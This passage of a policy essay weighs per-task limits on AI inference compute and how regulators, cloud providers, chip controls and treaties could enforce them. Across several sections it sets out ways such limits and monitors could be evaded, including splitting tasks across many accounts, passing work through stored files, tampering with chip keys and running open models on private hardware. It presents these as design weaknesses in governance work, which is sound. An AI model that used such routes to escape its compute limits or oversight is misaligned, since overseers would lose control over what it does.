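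Limiting the number of actions avoids some of these problems. Actions are easier to observe than FLOPs, they count the same however the agent learned to do them, and counting them doesn't require knowing the model's size. But the link between the number of actions and danger is no better established than the link between compute and capability, and Osogami accepts that length isn't a direct measure of risk.

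The safety evidence is also weaker than it seems, because regulators could observe only a tiny sample of an agent's possible action sequences. An agent with 100 possible actions has 10^20 possible sequences of ten. In an appendix, Osogami doubts an alternative measure because good average behaviour can't rule out very rare and very harmful events. A good record with shorter sequences can't rule them out either.

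Most of the attribution problems also return. If 500 separate accounts each run an agent for 20 actions, each agent stays under a limit of 100, although together they take 10,000 actions. Nothing connects them in the graph unless someone already knows they belong together. Osogami admits having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. An agent can also pass its work to another through a stored file, without a record of the actions behind it. Consulting a human raises the same question as Aguirre's significant change, because a person who clicks "continue" without reading has technically been consulted.

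It can also be unclear what counts as one action. Running a program might count as one, even if the program sends a thousand emails. Osogami says an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to make sure each one is safe. Applied strictly, that would rule out most coding agents, which can write and run arbitrary code.

An action limit also does not restrict how long an agent reasons. An agent could reason for a billion tokens and then deliver a working exploit in a single action. Osogami's measure suits an agent that might do harm through a long series of steps in the outside world, but it offers little protection against a single dangerous answer that takes an enormous amount of compute to find.

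## Enforcing a limit in clouds, companies and across borders

A limit works only if someone can stop a task that reaches it. Who can do that depends on who controls the chips. A company that hosts a model can refuse a customer's next request. A cloud company that rents out bare chips can end the rental, but it usually doesn't know which model its customer is running. An AI company using its own model would have to stop itself. If a person runs an openly released model on their own machine, nobody else can stop the task.

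### Customers of a hosted model

Rate limits already include most of the mechanisms that a legal limit would need. The provider counts each account's requests and tokens. Once an account reaches its quota for the minute, the provider answers further requests with an error and says how long to wait. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all do this. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute on its first tier and 4,000 on its fourth, and it also sets token quotas. An agent's scaffold normally waits and tries again, so the quota delays a task without ending it.

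Spending limits are closer to a cap because work stops when the limit is reached. Anthropic offers one for each workspace, a separate area within a customer's account. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a $1,000 limit would stop an agent using it after at most 25 million output tokens. But the customer sets the limit to control its own costs and can raise it.

Providers also raise their quotas as customers spend more. OpenAI has five paid tiers, which customers reach once they have paid $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. This makes sense as protection against fraud and unpaid bills, but it is backwards as a safety rule because the customers who can afford the largest runs get the highest limits.

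A provider that used these quotas to enforce a legal limit would need a total for the whole task, which a count that resets every minute doesn't provide. It would also have to combine counts that it now keeps separate. Anthropic has separate quotas for batches of requests and for agents that it hosts, OpenAI has one for each model, and Amazon sets them by region as well as by model. A customer who uses several services, models or regions therefore gets several allowances. Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models, so a complete total would have to cover more than one company. The law would have to specify who may raise a limit and for what reason, and an inspector would need some way to check the count.

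Resellers make the combined total harder to calculate. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day (Miller 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*), about 190 times the output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. The provider that runs a request may know only the reseller, not the customer, so the limit would have to apply to resellers too.

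Providers can punish customers who break the rules. Anthropic's usage policy lets it slow, suspend or close an account, and its privacy policy lets it ask for identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. Ansari distinguishes these requests from the full identity checks that regulators require banks to carry out.

Private inference could make suspicious use harder to investigate. As Miller describes it, the customer's prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine at the provider, where only approved code can read it. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the running code. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. A provider that can't read the prompts can't use them to work out which requests belong together. It could still count tokens if the approved code included a meter that reports only the count. To apply a per-task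 limit, that code would also have to sort the requests into tasks.

### Renters of cloud chips

Many customers rent machines and bring their own model. The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they are renting and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. It normally can't see the model or count the tokens.

Rental records give an upper bound on a customer's compute. Eight Nvidia H100s running for 30 days at their theoretical top speed perform about 2×10^22 FLOP, enough for about a hundred tasks of a billion tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters. But the records can't show whether the customer used that compute for one task or a hundred.

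A cloud company could cap the total instead, but the cap would have to be impractically low. A billion-token task takes 2×10^20 FLOP, or about 56 hours on one H100 at top speed. Ruling out such a task would also stop customers from renting a single chip for a long weekend, for any purpose.

Identity checks have the same problem of scale. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI. Such customers are few, and they book thousands of chips for months. Someone running a finished model may need only one machine for a week, and would then look like any other small customer. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements, two of which include identity checks by compute providers. One plan would also restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

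Attestation might give cloud companies better evidence. A regulator could require renters to run approved software with a meter in it, and a certificate from the hardware would show whether they had. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell hardware that can produce these certificates. Ansari estimates that large providers would need two or three years to build attestation into their inference services, although some smaller ones already sell protected machines.

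It is less clear how well such machines resist attack. In a recent test, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected machines. Miller finds this troubling but notes that the sample is small. It is also impossible to tell from one case whether the hardware failed or something around it did.

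### AI companies using their own models

The Navier–Stokes run took place inside OpenAI, so no outside provider could have refused a request for compute. To enforce a limit on such a run, a regulator would have to rely on the company's own controls, checked by auditors with access to its workload logs.

An auditor would first have to separate the company's own use from its customers' use. Lifland points out that a company could do research with a model it has released publicly and bring the results back in, or could use a competitor's model. A company that had reached a per-task limit on its internal systems could do the same.

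Timing is a bigger difficulty. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their use of compute about every two weeks, but OpenAI's agents finished their proof in 88 hours. An auditor reading the next report would learn about a run of that length after it was over. To stop a task in progress, the limit would have to be built into the software that assigns chips to jobs. That software could refuse more compute until someone with authority approved it, and auditors could test it and look for jobs that had bypassed it.

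The reports could still deter a company if false ones carried a penalty. Larsen and Dean want companies to include them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They accept that executives might lie or that employees might hide work from leadership, but they expect a chief executive and board who face liability to check the figures more carefully themselves.

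Inspectors could also work inside the company, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes for an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. This is more intrusive than any measurement of chips, but it suits a per-task limit better because an inspector who can read the staff's messages would quickly learn that 10,000 agents are working on the same equations. Either country might refuse to let the other's officials read its most valuable trade secrets.

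It is also unclear whether European law covers AI systems that companies use internally. Ord interprets the AI Act's duties as starting when a company places a model on the market. Ansari cites legal research by Matteo Pistillo that finds the Act does apply to internal use, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how to enforce this for inference.

### Owners of hardware running open models

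Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account. The developer could train the model to stop after a certain amount of work, but users could train that behavior out. A limit in the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, is even weaker because users can edit that software.

Ansari concludes that when a model runs on a private machine outside any network, a regulator can monitor only the hardware. Networks such as Petals further complicate enforcement by splitting one request among computers that belong to different people, so each owner handles only part of the work.

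The cost of chips still restricts what owners can do. If an H100 ran a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of the chip's top speed, a billion-token task would take 23 days of chip time, which a determined individual could afford. A model of that size wouldn't fit on one chip, but the total work would be the same when shared among several. The Navier–Stokes output would take more than eight years of chip time, or about three days on 1,000 chips.

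This supports Ord's view that a shift to heavy inference would make open-weight models somewhat less important. Free weights are worth less to someone who can't pay to run them at length. The argument is much weaker for an attacker with a single target, because the hardest hacking exercises in the AI Security Institute's tests needed only tens of millions of tokens. At the same assumed speed, 50 million tokens take a little over a day of chip time.

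### Controls built into chips

If no company stands between the owner and the model, the only place left for a limit is the chip itself. The table shows how many of the eight treaty plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include each kind of control.

| Control | What it restricts | Plans that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Metered licence | How long or how much a chip may compute before it needs a new licence | 3 |
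| Speed or precision limit | How fast a chip may compute, or in which number formats | 2 |
| Connection limit | How quickly chips may exchange data | 5 |
| Kill switch | Whether a chip may run at all | 4 |

With a metered licence, a chip would count its operations. A regulator would issue a digitally signed file that permits a set number of them, and the chip would check the signature before continuing. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner loaded a new licence. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, so the owner could deliver the file by hand.

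The licence would cover a chip's total computing, and tasks and chips don't match one to one. A licence for 2×10^20 FLOP would let an H100 run at full speed for 56 hours, perhaps handling thousands of customers' requests. But one large task could draw on a hundred chips and use only a small part of each licence. Licences would be more useful for controlling a company's or country's total computing.

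A speed limit has a similar weakness, since an operator whose chips run at half speed can use twice as many. It delays work much only when the work needs a long series of steps done in order, and like a rate cap, it doesn't stop someone who can wait.

Sellers already limit some aspects of a chip's performance at the factory. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China, such as the A800, which has slower connections to other chips, and the H20, which has much lower computing speed. A regulator can't adjust these limits after the sale. Metered licences for AI chips remain a proposal.

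All such controls depend on the owner being unable to tamper with the chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verifying international agreements warns that current chips aren't built to resist a well-resourced attacker. Such an attacker could extract the private key that a chip uses to identify itself and then make the chip report a false location. The attacker could presumably make it report a false count of operations too. New protections would do little about the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that already exist, unless their makers could add controls through a software update.

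### Why slow connections hinder training more than inference

A large training run uses many racks of chips. Usually, each rack works on different text and calculates how the model's parameters should change, and then the racks combine their results before the next step. They therefore have to exchange about as many numbers as the model has parameters at each step.

For inference, one rack can often hold the whole model, and the data entering and leaving it is mainly text, at a few bytes per token. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes two ways to slow training while still allowing inference. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections at internet speeds, such as 100 megabytes a second. Or they could attach devices to the cables to verify that data moves at an even lower rate, such as 100 kilobytes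 a second.

The effect is easy to calculate for a model with a trillion parameters, if each number in the update takes one byte and each token takes four. The last column assumes that the limit applies to each rack.

| Connection speed | Time to send one full update | Tokens a rack can send per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 2.5 seconds | 100 billion |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 25 million |
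| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 25,000 |

The strictest limit makes ordinary training across racks unworkable. It could slow a busy inference rack somewhat, but 17 racks could still send the roughly 410,000 tokens a second that the Navier–Stokes agents wrote on average. The agents' messages and the text they read from elsewhere would add to the traffic, though agents on the same rack could exchange text without using the restricted cables.

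Training methods that communicate less would weaken the effect. They let racks work separately for longer and compress what they send. Compressing each update a hundredfold would cut the sending time to about 28 hours at the lowest speed and 100 seconds at the middle one. Slower exchanges can also make training less efficient, so the real delay is hard to predict.

This selectivity is a drawback for anyone who wants to limit inference, because an operator who can no longer train on a cluster can still run an existing model on it and has good reason to. Connection limits could therefore support a pause in training while leaving more chips available for very large inference tasks.

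### Checking that chips only run approved models

Inference-only verification is a stricter way to enforce a pause. Lui (2026) uses the term in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* for methods that establish that monitored chips run only permitted models and aren't training new ones. MIRI explains that states would need this because most chips that run AI can also train it, so a country that says it is only running models has to be able to prove it.

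One method is to repeat a sample of the work. The operator commits in advance to a set of approved models. For each output, a device then records a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if the output did. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a design in which the device that receives all the outputs can only calculate hashes. A separate, secure computer reruns a small fraction of the work and checks that the hashes match. It can also examine the content, but it reports to the outside world only whether the exchange complied with the treaty and whether the calculation gave the same result.

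The sample can be small. If inspectors check a random fraction q of all outputs, an operator who falsifies n of them escapes detection with probability

(1 − q)^n

If one output in a thousand is checked, an operator who falsifies 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsifies 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. This assumes that the operator can't predict which outputs will be checked and that the same calculation always gives exactly the same result. Ordinary AI software often doesn't guarantee identical results, because small differences in the order of operations can change the output.

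Cryptographic proofs could allow checks without showing anyone the work. In September 2026, Ansari judged that proofs for leading models were too slow for commercial use. The cryptography was well established, but the engineering to run it at scale was missing. Ansari's rating corresponds to a wait of roughly five to ten years, which now looks too pessimistic. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic's system produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. At that speed, proving the whole Navier–Stokes output would take 37 years of chip time, but proving one token in a thousand would take two weeks. Proofs would take longer for a model that uses more parameters per token than Maverick's 17 billion. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

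None of this would enforce a per-task limit. If an approved model spends a billion tokens on one exploit, every token passes the check. The Navier–Stokes run could also have passed, except that OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A rule that froze the list of approved models would have prevented that switch.

Lui thinks work on inference-only verification should continue, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The alternative is to verify training, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. This would allow some training, whereas inference-only verification suits a full pause in training.

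Inference is probably easier to verify than training, which is a reason to start with it. Lui agrees that training is arguably harder to verify, and cites *AI 2040*, a plan that would verify inference first and training later. A government that wants a pause soon may prefer the method likely to be ready sooner. But the choice also affects what inspectors learn to measure. To verify a FLOP limit on training, they have to establish how much compute went into one declared project. That is much closer to what a per-task limit needs than checking which model is running.

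### When the operator is a state

A government that runs models in its own data centers can ignore every control that depends on an honest provider. Ansari examined how well twenty ways of governing inference work against different opponents. The table shows how many Ansari rates as adequate against someone using another organization's service and against someone running their own.

| Opponent's resources | Using another's service | Operating their own |
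|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | None |

Ansari rates 17 of the methods as inadequate against a state that operates its own systems, and three as partly effective. Two of the three, protected hardware and cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, rely on keys that are hard to forge, although a state might be able to steal them. The third is rate limiting, which Ansari includes because even a state, in his view, has to use commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. That reasoning is weak, because a state with enough chips of its own doesn't need a commercial platform, and a secret project would probably avoid one.

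The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked the ratings of how ready seven of the methods were for use and agreed with five, but didn't check the ratings of how the methods perform against different opponents. The general conclusion is still hard to dispute, because anyone relying on a government's count of its own tokens has to trust that government.

An international agreement would therefore have to start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. If every chip sits in a known building with inspectors, cameras and power meters, the authorities can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make the essential parts. For example, only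 ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Finding hidden chips is much harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part to fail first as dangerous work comes to require less hardware. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include chips in China and at smaller companies. Most of them may not be hidden, but outsiders don't know where they all are.

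Those detection limits were reasonable for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but they are poorly suited to inference. A building with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably spot, could produce the Navier–Stokes output in about three days at 10% of its top speed. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which can run smaller models.

Scientific advisers to the United Nations have begun to treat inference as something to verify. UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes how people use models, and the size and speed of the compute that runs them, among the claims that one party might have to prove to another. But David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the tools for verification aren't ready to deploy. If countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to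 close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, they could switch the data centers back on. A treaty with a per-task limit couldn't rely on a general shutdown, because its purpose would be to let ordinary inference continue.

Countries without large data centers would depend on providers elsewhere to enforce a limit. A request can start in one country, go to a provider based in a second, and run in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. Ansari argues that much of the world has real influence only over how people use AI, because the training happens elsewhere. Such a country could require providers to apply a limit to customers within its borders, but it would have to trust each provider's count of the compute used. It could do nothing about a large task that someone abroad ran against its networks.

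## Where to set a limit and what it would cost civilian users

Even if a government could enforce a per-task limit, the tasks with known token counts suggest that no limit would stop dangerous work without also stopping useful work. A limit low enough to stop the hardest measured hacking would also stop many day-long software jobs, and any limit that allowed large research projects would allow that hacking too.

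### Four possible limits

The estimates here count every token an agent reads or writes, as AISI does. A power law through its hacking time horizons for the most capable models, 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million, gives

hours of human work ≈ 2 × (tokens ÷ 2.5 million)^0.65

so ten times the tokens allow tasks about four and a half times as long. Only the 10-million row in the table below falls between the two measured points. The other rows are extrapolations, though the figure of about 100 hours for a billion tokens fits the weeks of engineering work in the MirrorCode test. All the figures assume an 80% success rate, and they could be quite different for work other than hacking.

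The price per token depends on how many of the tokens are cached input. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the hypothetical 22-million-token session used earlier to convert tokens into FLOP costs about $0.47 per million tokens. If every token were output, the price would be $40 per million. The table uses these two rates as its range.

One real project falls in between. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. This cost just under $20,000, or about $9 per million tokens at early-2026 prices.

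Two results in mathematics also have token counts. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, reports that its system used 7 million tokens and 110 minutes to solve a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026) describes a run of 31 million output tokens in which Claude directed 60 subagents and improved a lower bound for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. If these agents read as many tokens for each one they wrote as the compiler agents did, the total was about 470 million.

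Each row lists tasks that fit under its limit but not under the one above it.

| Limit (tokens) | Human work within reach | Price | Hacking that now fits | Useful work that now fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 hour | $0.50–$40 | Exercises of up to an hour | Chat answers, small bug fixes |
| 10 million | 5 hours | $5–$400 | Most exercises that agents can solve | The Putnam problem |
| 100 million | 22 hours | $50–$4,000 | The hardest exercises (up to 50 million), The Last Ones (30 million) | Software jobs of up to three days |
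| 1 billion | 100 hours | $500–$40,000 | Some further exercises | MirrorCode, probably the zeta function result |
| None | – | – | Unknown | The C compiler, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |

To stop an agent from completing The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, a regulator would have to set the limit below 30 million tokens. By the same formula, a software job that takes a person eight hours needs about 21 million, so only a limit in the narrow range between those figures would stop the attack and still allow the job. A limit of 10 million would stop both.

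A limit of 100 million tokens looks like the worst choice of the four. It would allow nearly all the hacking that evaluators have measured, while stopping the compiler and probably the zeta function result. It would mainly help against attacks larger than anyone has tested. Such attacks may well exist, since the newest models still improve on the hacking exercises above 100 million tokens, but nobody knows how much harm the limit would prevent. A billion-token limit has the same uncertain benefit and would disrupt civilian users much less. Each of the four limits would also allow more every year, as models come to need fewer tokens for the same work.

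Civilian users lose fairly little on tasks just over the limit. A person who charges $100 an hour would charge $2,200 for 22 hours of work, and an agent's tokens for the same job cost between $50 and $4,000. Users lose more on projects far above the limit, which people could do only over years or not at all.

### What ordinary users spend

No AI company appears to publish how many tokens its customers use per task, or what share of all tokens goes to its heaviest users. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can say how many people any of these limits would affect.

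The nearest public data measure hours of use rather than tokens. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This shows how much coding agents now matter to their users, but the number of tokens used in an hour can vary widely. The sample also averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is little help in estimating how concentrated heavy use is.

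If most of those 20 hours go into jobs that would take a person an hour or two, a rough guess is that each job uses one to three million tokens. A limit of 1 million tokens would then interrupt programmers throughout the day, while a limit of 10 million would mostly affect those who give an agent a full day's work at once.

Averages could also hide a few enormous users. Ord, speaking to 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, considers a customer who uses a million times the normal inference compute on one important task. If one customer in a million did this, they would account for half of all the compute, while the typical customer's usage would look the same.

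Almost all the evidence about research teams comes from announcements of success. Companies have little reason to publish the token count of a long run that failed, so outsiders can't tell how many long runs there are or how often they succeed.

Providers could easily fill part of this gap. If each published the share of its accounts that pass 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens in a month, a regulator would have a rough upper bound on how many customers a limit could affect. This would be much better than a guess, though it would miss tasks that run for longer than a month or across several accounts.

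### Long runs in mathematics

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to rewrite the proof so that the proof assistant Lean could check every step. Mathematicians expected this to take years, but in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days.

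According to Anthropic, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and generated about 6 billion output tokens. They ran on an unreleased model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At the price of Fable 5.2, the output alone would cost $240,000. The agents averaged 23 million output tokens an hour, so even if input tokens didn't count toward the limit, they would have reached a limit of 10 million tokens in 26 minutes, 100 million in under four and a half hours, and a billion in less than two days.

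But a formal proof is unusually easy to divide. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, at an average of 200,000 output tokens each, or perhaps 3 million tokens with input included. Lean checks each proof the same way, whoever wrote it. The average theorem would fit under a limit of 10 million tokens if each counted as a separate task, but the whole project would exceed every limit in the table if it counted as one. How much a limit would hinder mathematicians therefore depends heavily on how the law defines a task.

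Dividing the work also takes good organisation. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of the dependencies between theorems and helps agents choose what to prove next.

Axiom took on a larger project, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. At the Fermat project's rate of about 460 output tokens per line, that would take about 20 billion tokens, though Axiom's system may have used tokens at a different rate.

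Besides confirming a famous result, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious of them related to the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Many other mathematical results rely on the classification, so an undetected gap in it could have affected them too.

Some mathematicians doubt that more runs of this size are always good. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a well-coordinated effort could greatly help mathematical discovery, but a badly done one would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. A limit that slowed the rush might therefore harm mathematics less than the token counts suggest. But it would be a clumsy way to improve coordination, because it would stop careful and careless projects alike.

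Individuals can now do long runs too. Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, using three personal Claude Max subscriptions, the company's most expensive consumer plans. A small group of amateurs could presumably do something similar, so a per-task limit might affect them as well.

### Why defenders need as much compute as attackers

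Defenders who want to repair a program and attackers who want to break into it both start by looking for its flaws. A given model needs about the same number of tokens for that search whatever the user plans to do with the results. If anything, defenders need more, because they have to keep searching after the first useful flaw, where an attacker can stop.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each search finds any given flaw with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. One search finds at least one flaw with probability

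1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

which may be all the attacker needs. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the defender needs 21 searches. In practice, repeated searches by the same model probably tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the defender's job harder still. Defenders do have some advantages. They can search before releasing the program, they may have documents the attacker lacks, and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

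AI companies have already used models to find security flaws in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a few months later, the stronger Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 potential flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity.

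Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that checks had confirmed 1,094 flaws of high or critical severity, but developers had patched only 97 flaws. This weakens the case for letting agents search without a compute limit, at least for now, because finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. But agents can also use tokens to check reported flaws and write patches, so a tight limit could slow the work that defenders are already behind on.

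Proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is probably the defence that needs the most compute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can find flaws but can't rule them out, whereas a proof covers every input within its scope.

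That scope is fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of one type of computer. They are still long, at about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At the Fermat rate, each library would take nearly 700 million output tokens. The real figure could be much lower, because proofs about compiled code may contain a lot of repetitive text that ordinary software can generate.

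If the estimate is even roughly right, a limit of 100 million tokens would stop a defender from proving a library safe but leave an attacker enough to complete The Last Ones three times. Aguirre wants hard caps on compute, but Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* also calls for a national effort to use AI tools to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form. Aguirre's caps are loose enough to allow that work, but a tight per-task limit might not allow it.

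Defenders would also be more likely than attackers to obey the limit. A bank or software company would be legally bound by it, while a criminal could avoid it by running an open-weight model on private hardware. The limit would still restrict attackers who depend on commercial models, which matters if those models are much more capable than open-weight ones.

### Ways to soften the limit

Instead of banning tasks that exceed the limit, regulators could require users to report them and let the work continue. The Fermat project would have had to file one form, and regulators would get data on heavy use that they now lack. The main weakness is that an attack could be over before anyone read the report, because agents working at the rate of the Fermat agents would use 50 million tokens in about two hours.

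Users could be required to get a licence before starting a long run. A regulator would check who they are and what they want to do, and could refuse. But it would have to judge projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the Fermat project, only set out to see whether Claude could make progress, and the result went further than Peng expected. An honest application would have asked for far too little compute. A standing licence for a whole organisation would avoid that problem, but the regulator would then have to trust the organisation to police its own staff.

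Exempting whole fields from the limit, even obvious candidates such as mathematics, medicine and defensive security, could also exempt harmful projects, because you can't tell what a project is for from its field. Cryptography is a branch of mathematics, so an exemption for mathematics would cover attempts to break the codes that protect bank transfers. An exemption for defensive security would cover every search for security flaws, including an attacker's.

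It might work better to exempt only runs whose agents have no internet access and can send out only proofs that a program like Lean accepts. Even this would not be fully safe for proofs about software. While verifying the 123 libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and an attacker could attempt a proof just to find bugs from where it fails.

**Limits could apply only to the strongest models.** Most people could then use cheaper models without any limit, and some evidence suggests that weaker models can't match stronger ones by using more compute. Carlini gave the same compiler project to successive versions of Claude. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real program, and only Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini doesn't say whether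 the earlier models had the same budget.

In the hacking results, an older model with a large inference budget outdid the strongest models with a small one, which suggests that allowing unlimited use of older models would undo much of the limit. The regulator would also have to keep moving the line between strong and weak models. Ord suggests testing what a model can do with a large inference budget, which is a better basis for that line than training compute. Ord adds that the EU's law would allow this change but California's SB 53 would not.

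One option is to require **human review at checkpoints**. An agent would stop after every 100 million output tokens until a person approved the next stage. The Fermat project would have needed 60 reviews in 11 days, which seems manageable. Some researchers already build in pauses for human review. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system from a team led by Tsinghua University that is formalising parts of the classification of finite simple groups. The system's longest single run lasted more than nine days, but it stops and asks a person to decide when it meets something doubtful.

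The weakness is that reviewers may not be able to read what they are approving. The Fermat agents wrote an average of 217,000 lines between such checkpoints, so a reviewer would have to rely on a summary, probably written by an AI. Review is more realistic for smaller projects. The C compiler has 100,000 lines, and with a review after every 100 million tokens of any kind, a programmer would have about 5,000 new lines to read each time. That might also ease Carlini's worry that people will see an agent's software pass its tests and use it without checking it themselves.

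Review by the user's own staff can catch accidents and agents that go off course, but it does nothing against deliberate misuse, because an attacker would approve every stage. Stopping an attacker would require an independent reviewer, and the user would then, in effect, need a licence that has to be renewed many times.

Of these designs, reporting burdens civilian users the least, and it would produce the evidence needed to judge the others. But it offers the weakest protection, so a government that expects serious attacks soon might not want to start with it.

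### Who would still get large budgets

Large inference budgets already go to people who can pay for them. Ord points out that when more inference produces better results, users with more money get more capable AI, which was much less true with earlier models. Ord told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI once sold access to the best system in the world for $20 a month, less than the price of a daily can of Coke. Andy Warhol had said that the president and a bum on the street corner drink the same Coke. Ord thinks the era when this was true of AI ended when OpenAI introduced a tier at ten times the price.

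A limit with no exceptions would narrow this gap by capping what the richest users can spend. If nobody could use more than 100 million output tokens on a task, nobody could spend more than $4,000 on it at the price of Fable 5.2. A student who can afford only $20 would be no better off unless the lower demand also made tokens cheaper.

If larger budgets require government permission, people who are good at getting permission have an advantage. A large company can employ staff to fill in applications, and a well-known university can vouch for its researchers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library has no such help, though the library may run on millions of computers. The group with three consumer subscriptions would probably give up rather than wait six months for a licence.

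Anthropic and other AI companies already decide which outsiders can afford some very large runs, by offering researchers free or discounted subscriptions, credits and grants. A public licensing office would take over part of that power. Lawmakers could require the office to publish the reasons for its decisions and hear appeals, which companies don't have to do when they hand out credits.

AI companies might benefit more than anyone else from a limit that applied only to their customers. Ord is most concerned about inference use outside the open market, where a company or its home government could use a million times the normal amount on work that matters to it. A customer-only limit would increase that advantage, because nobody else could legally buy as much inference as the company could use. Ord wants governments to demand more openness about what companies' internal models can do.

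Regulators need large compute budgets too. An evaluator who has to stay under the limit can't find out what agents can do above it, so can't tell whether the limit is in the right place. Ord suggests that very expensive runs could also serve as a warning. If a superhuman system cost a million dollars an hour, a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly might be worth $6 million, because governments would see what such systems could do before they became cheap. Any limit would need an exception for these evaluations and demonstrations.

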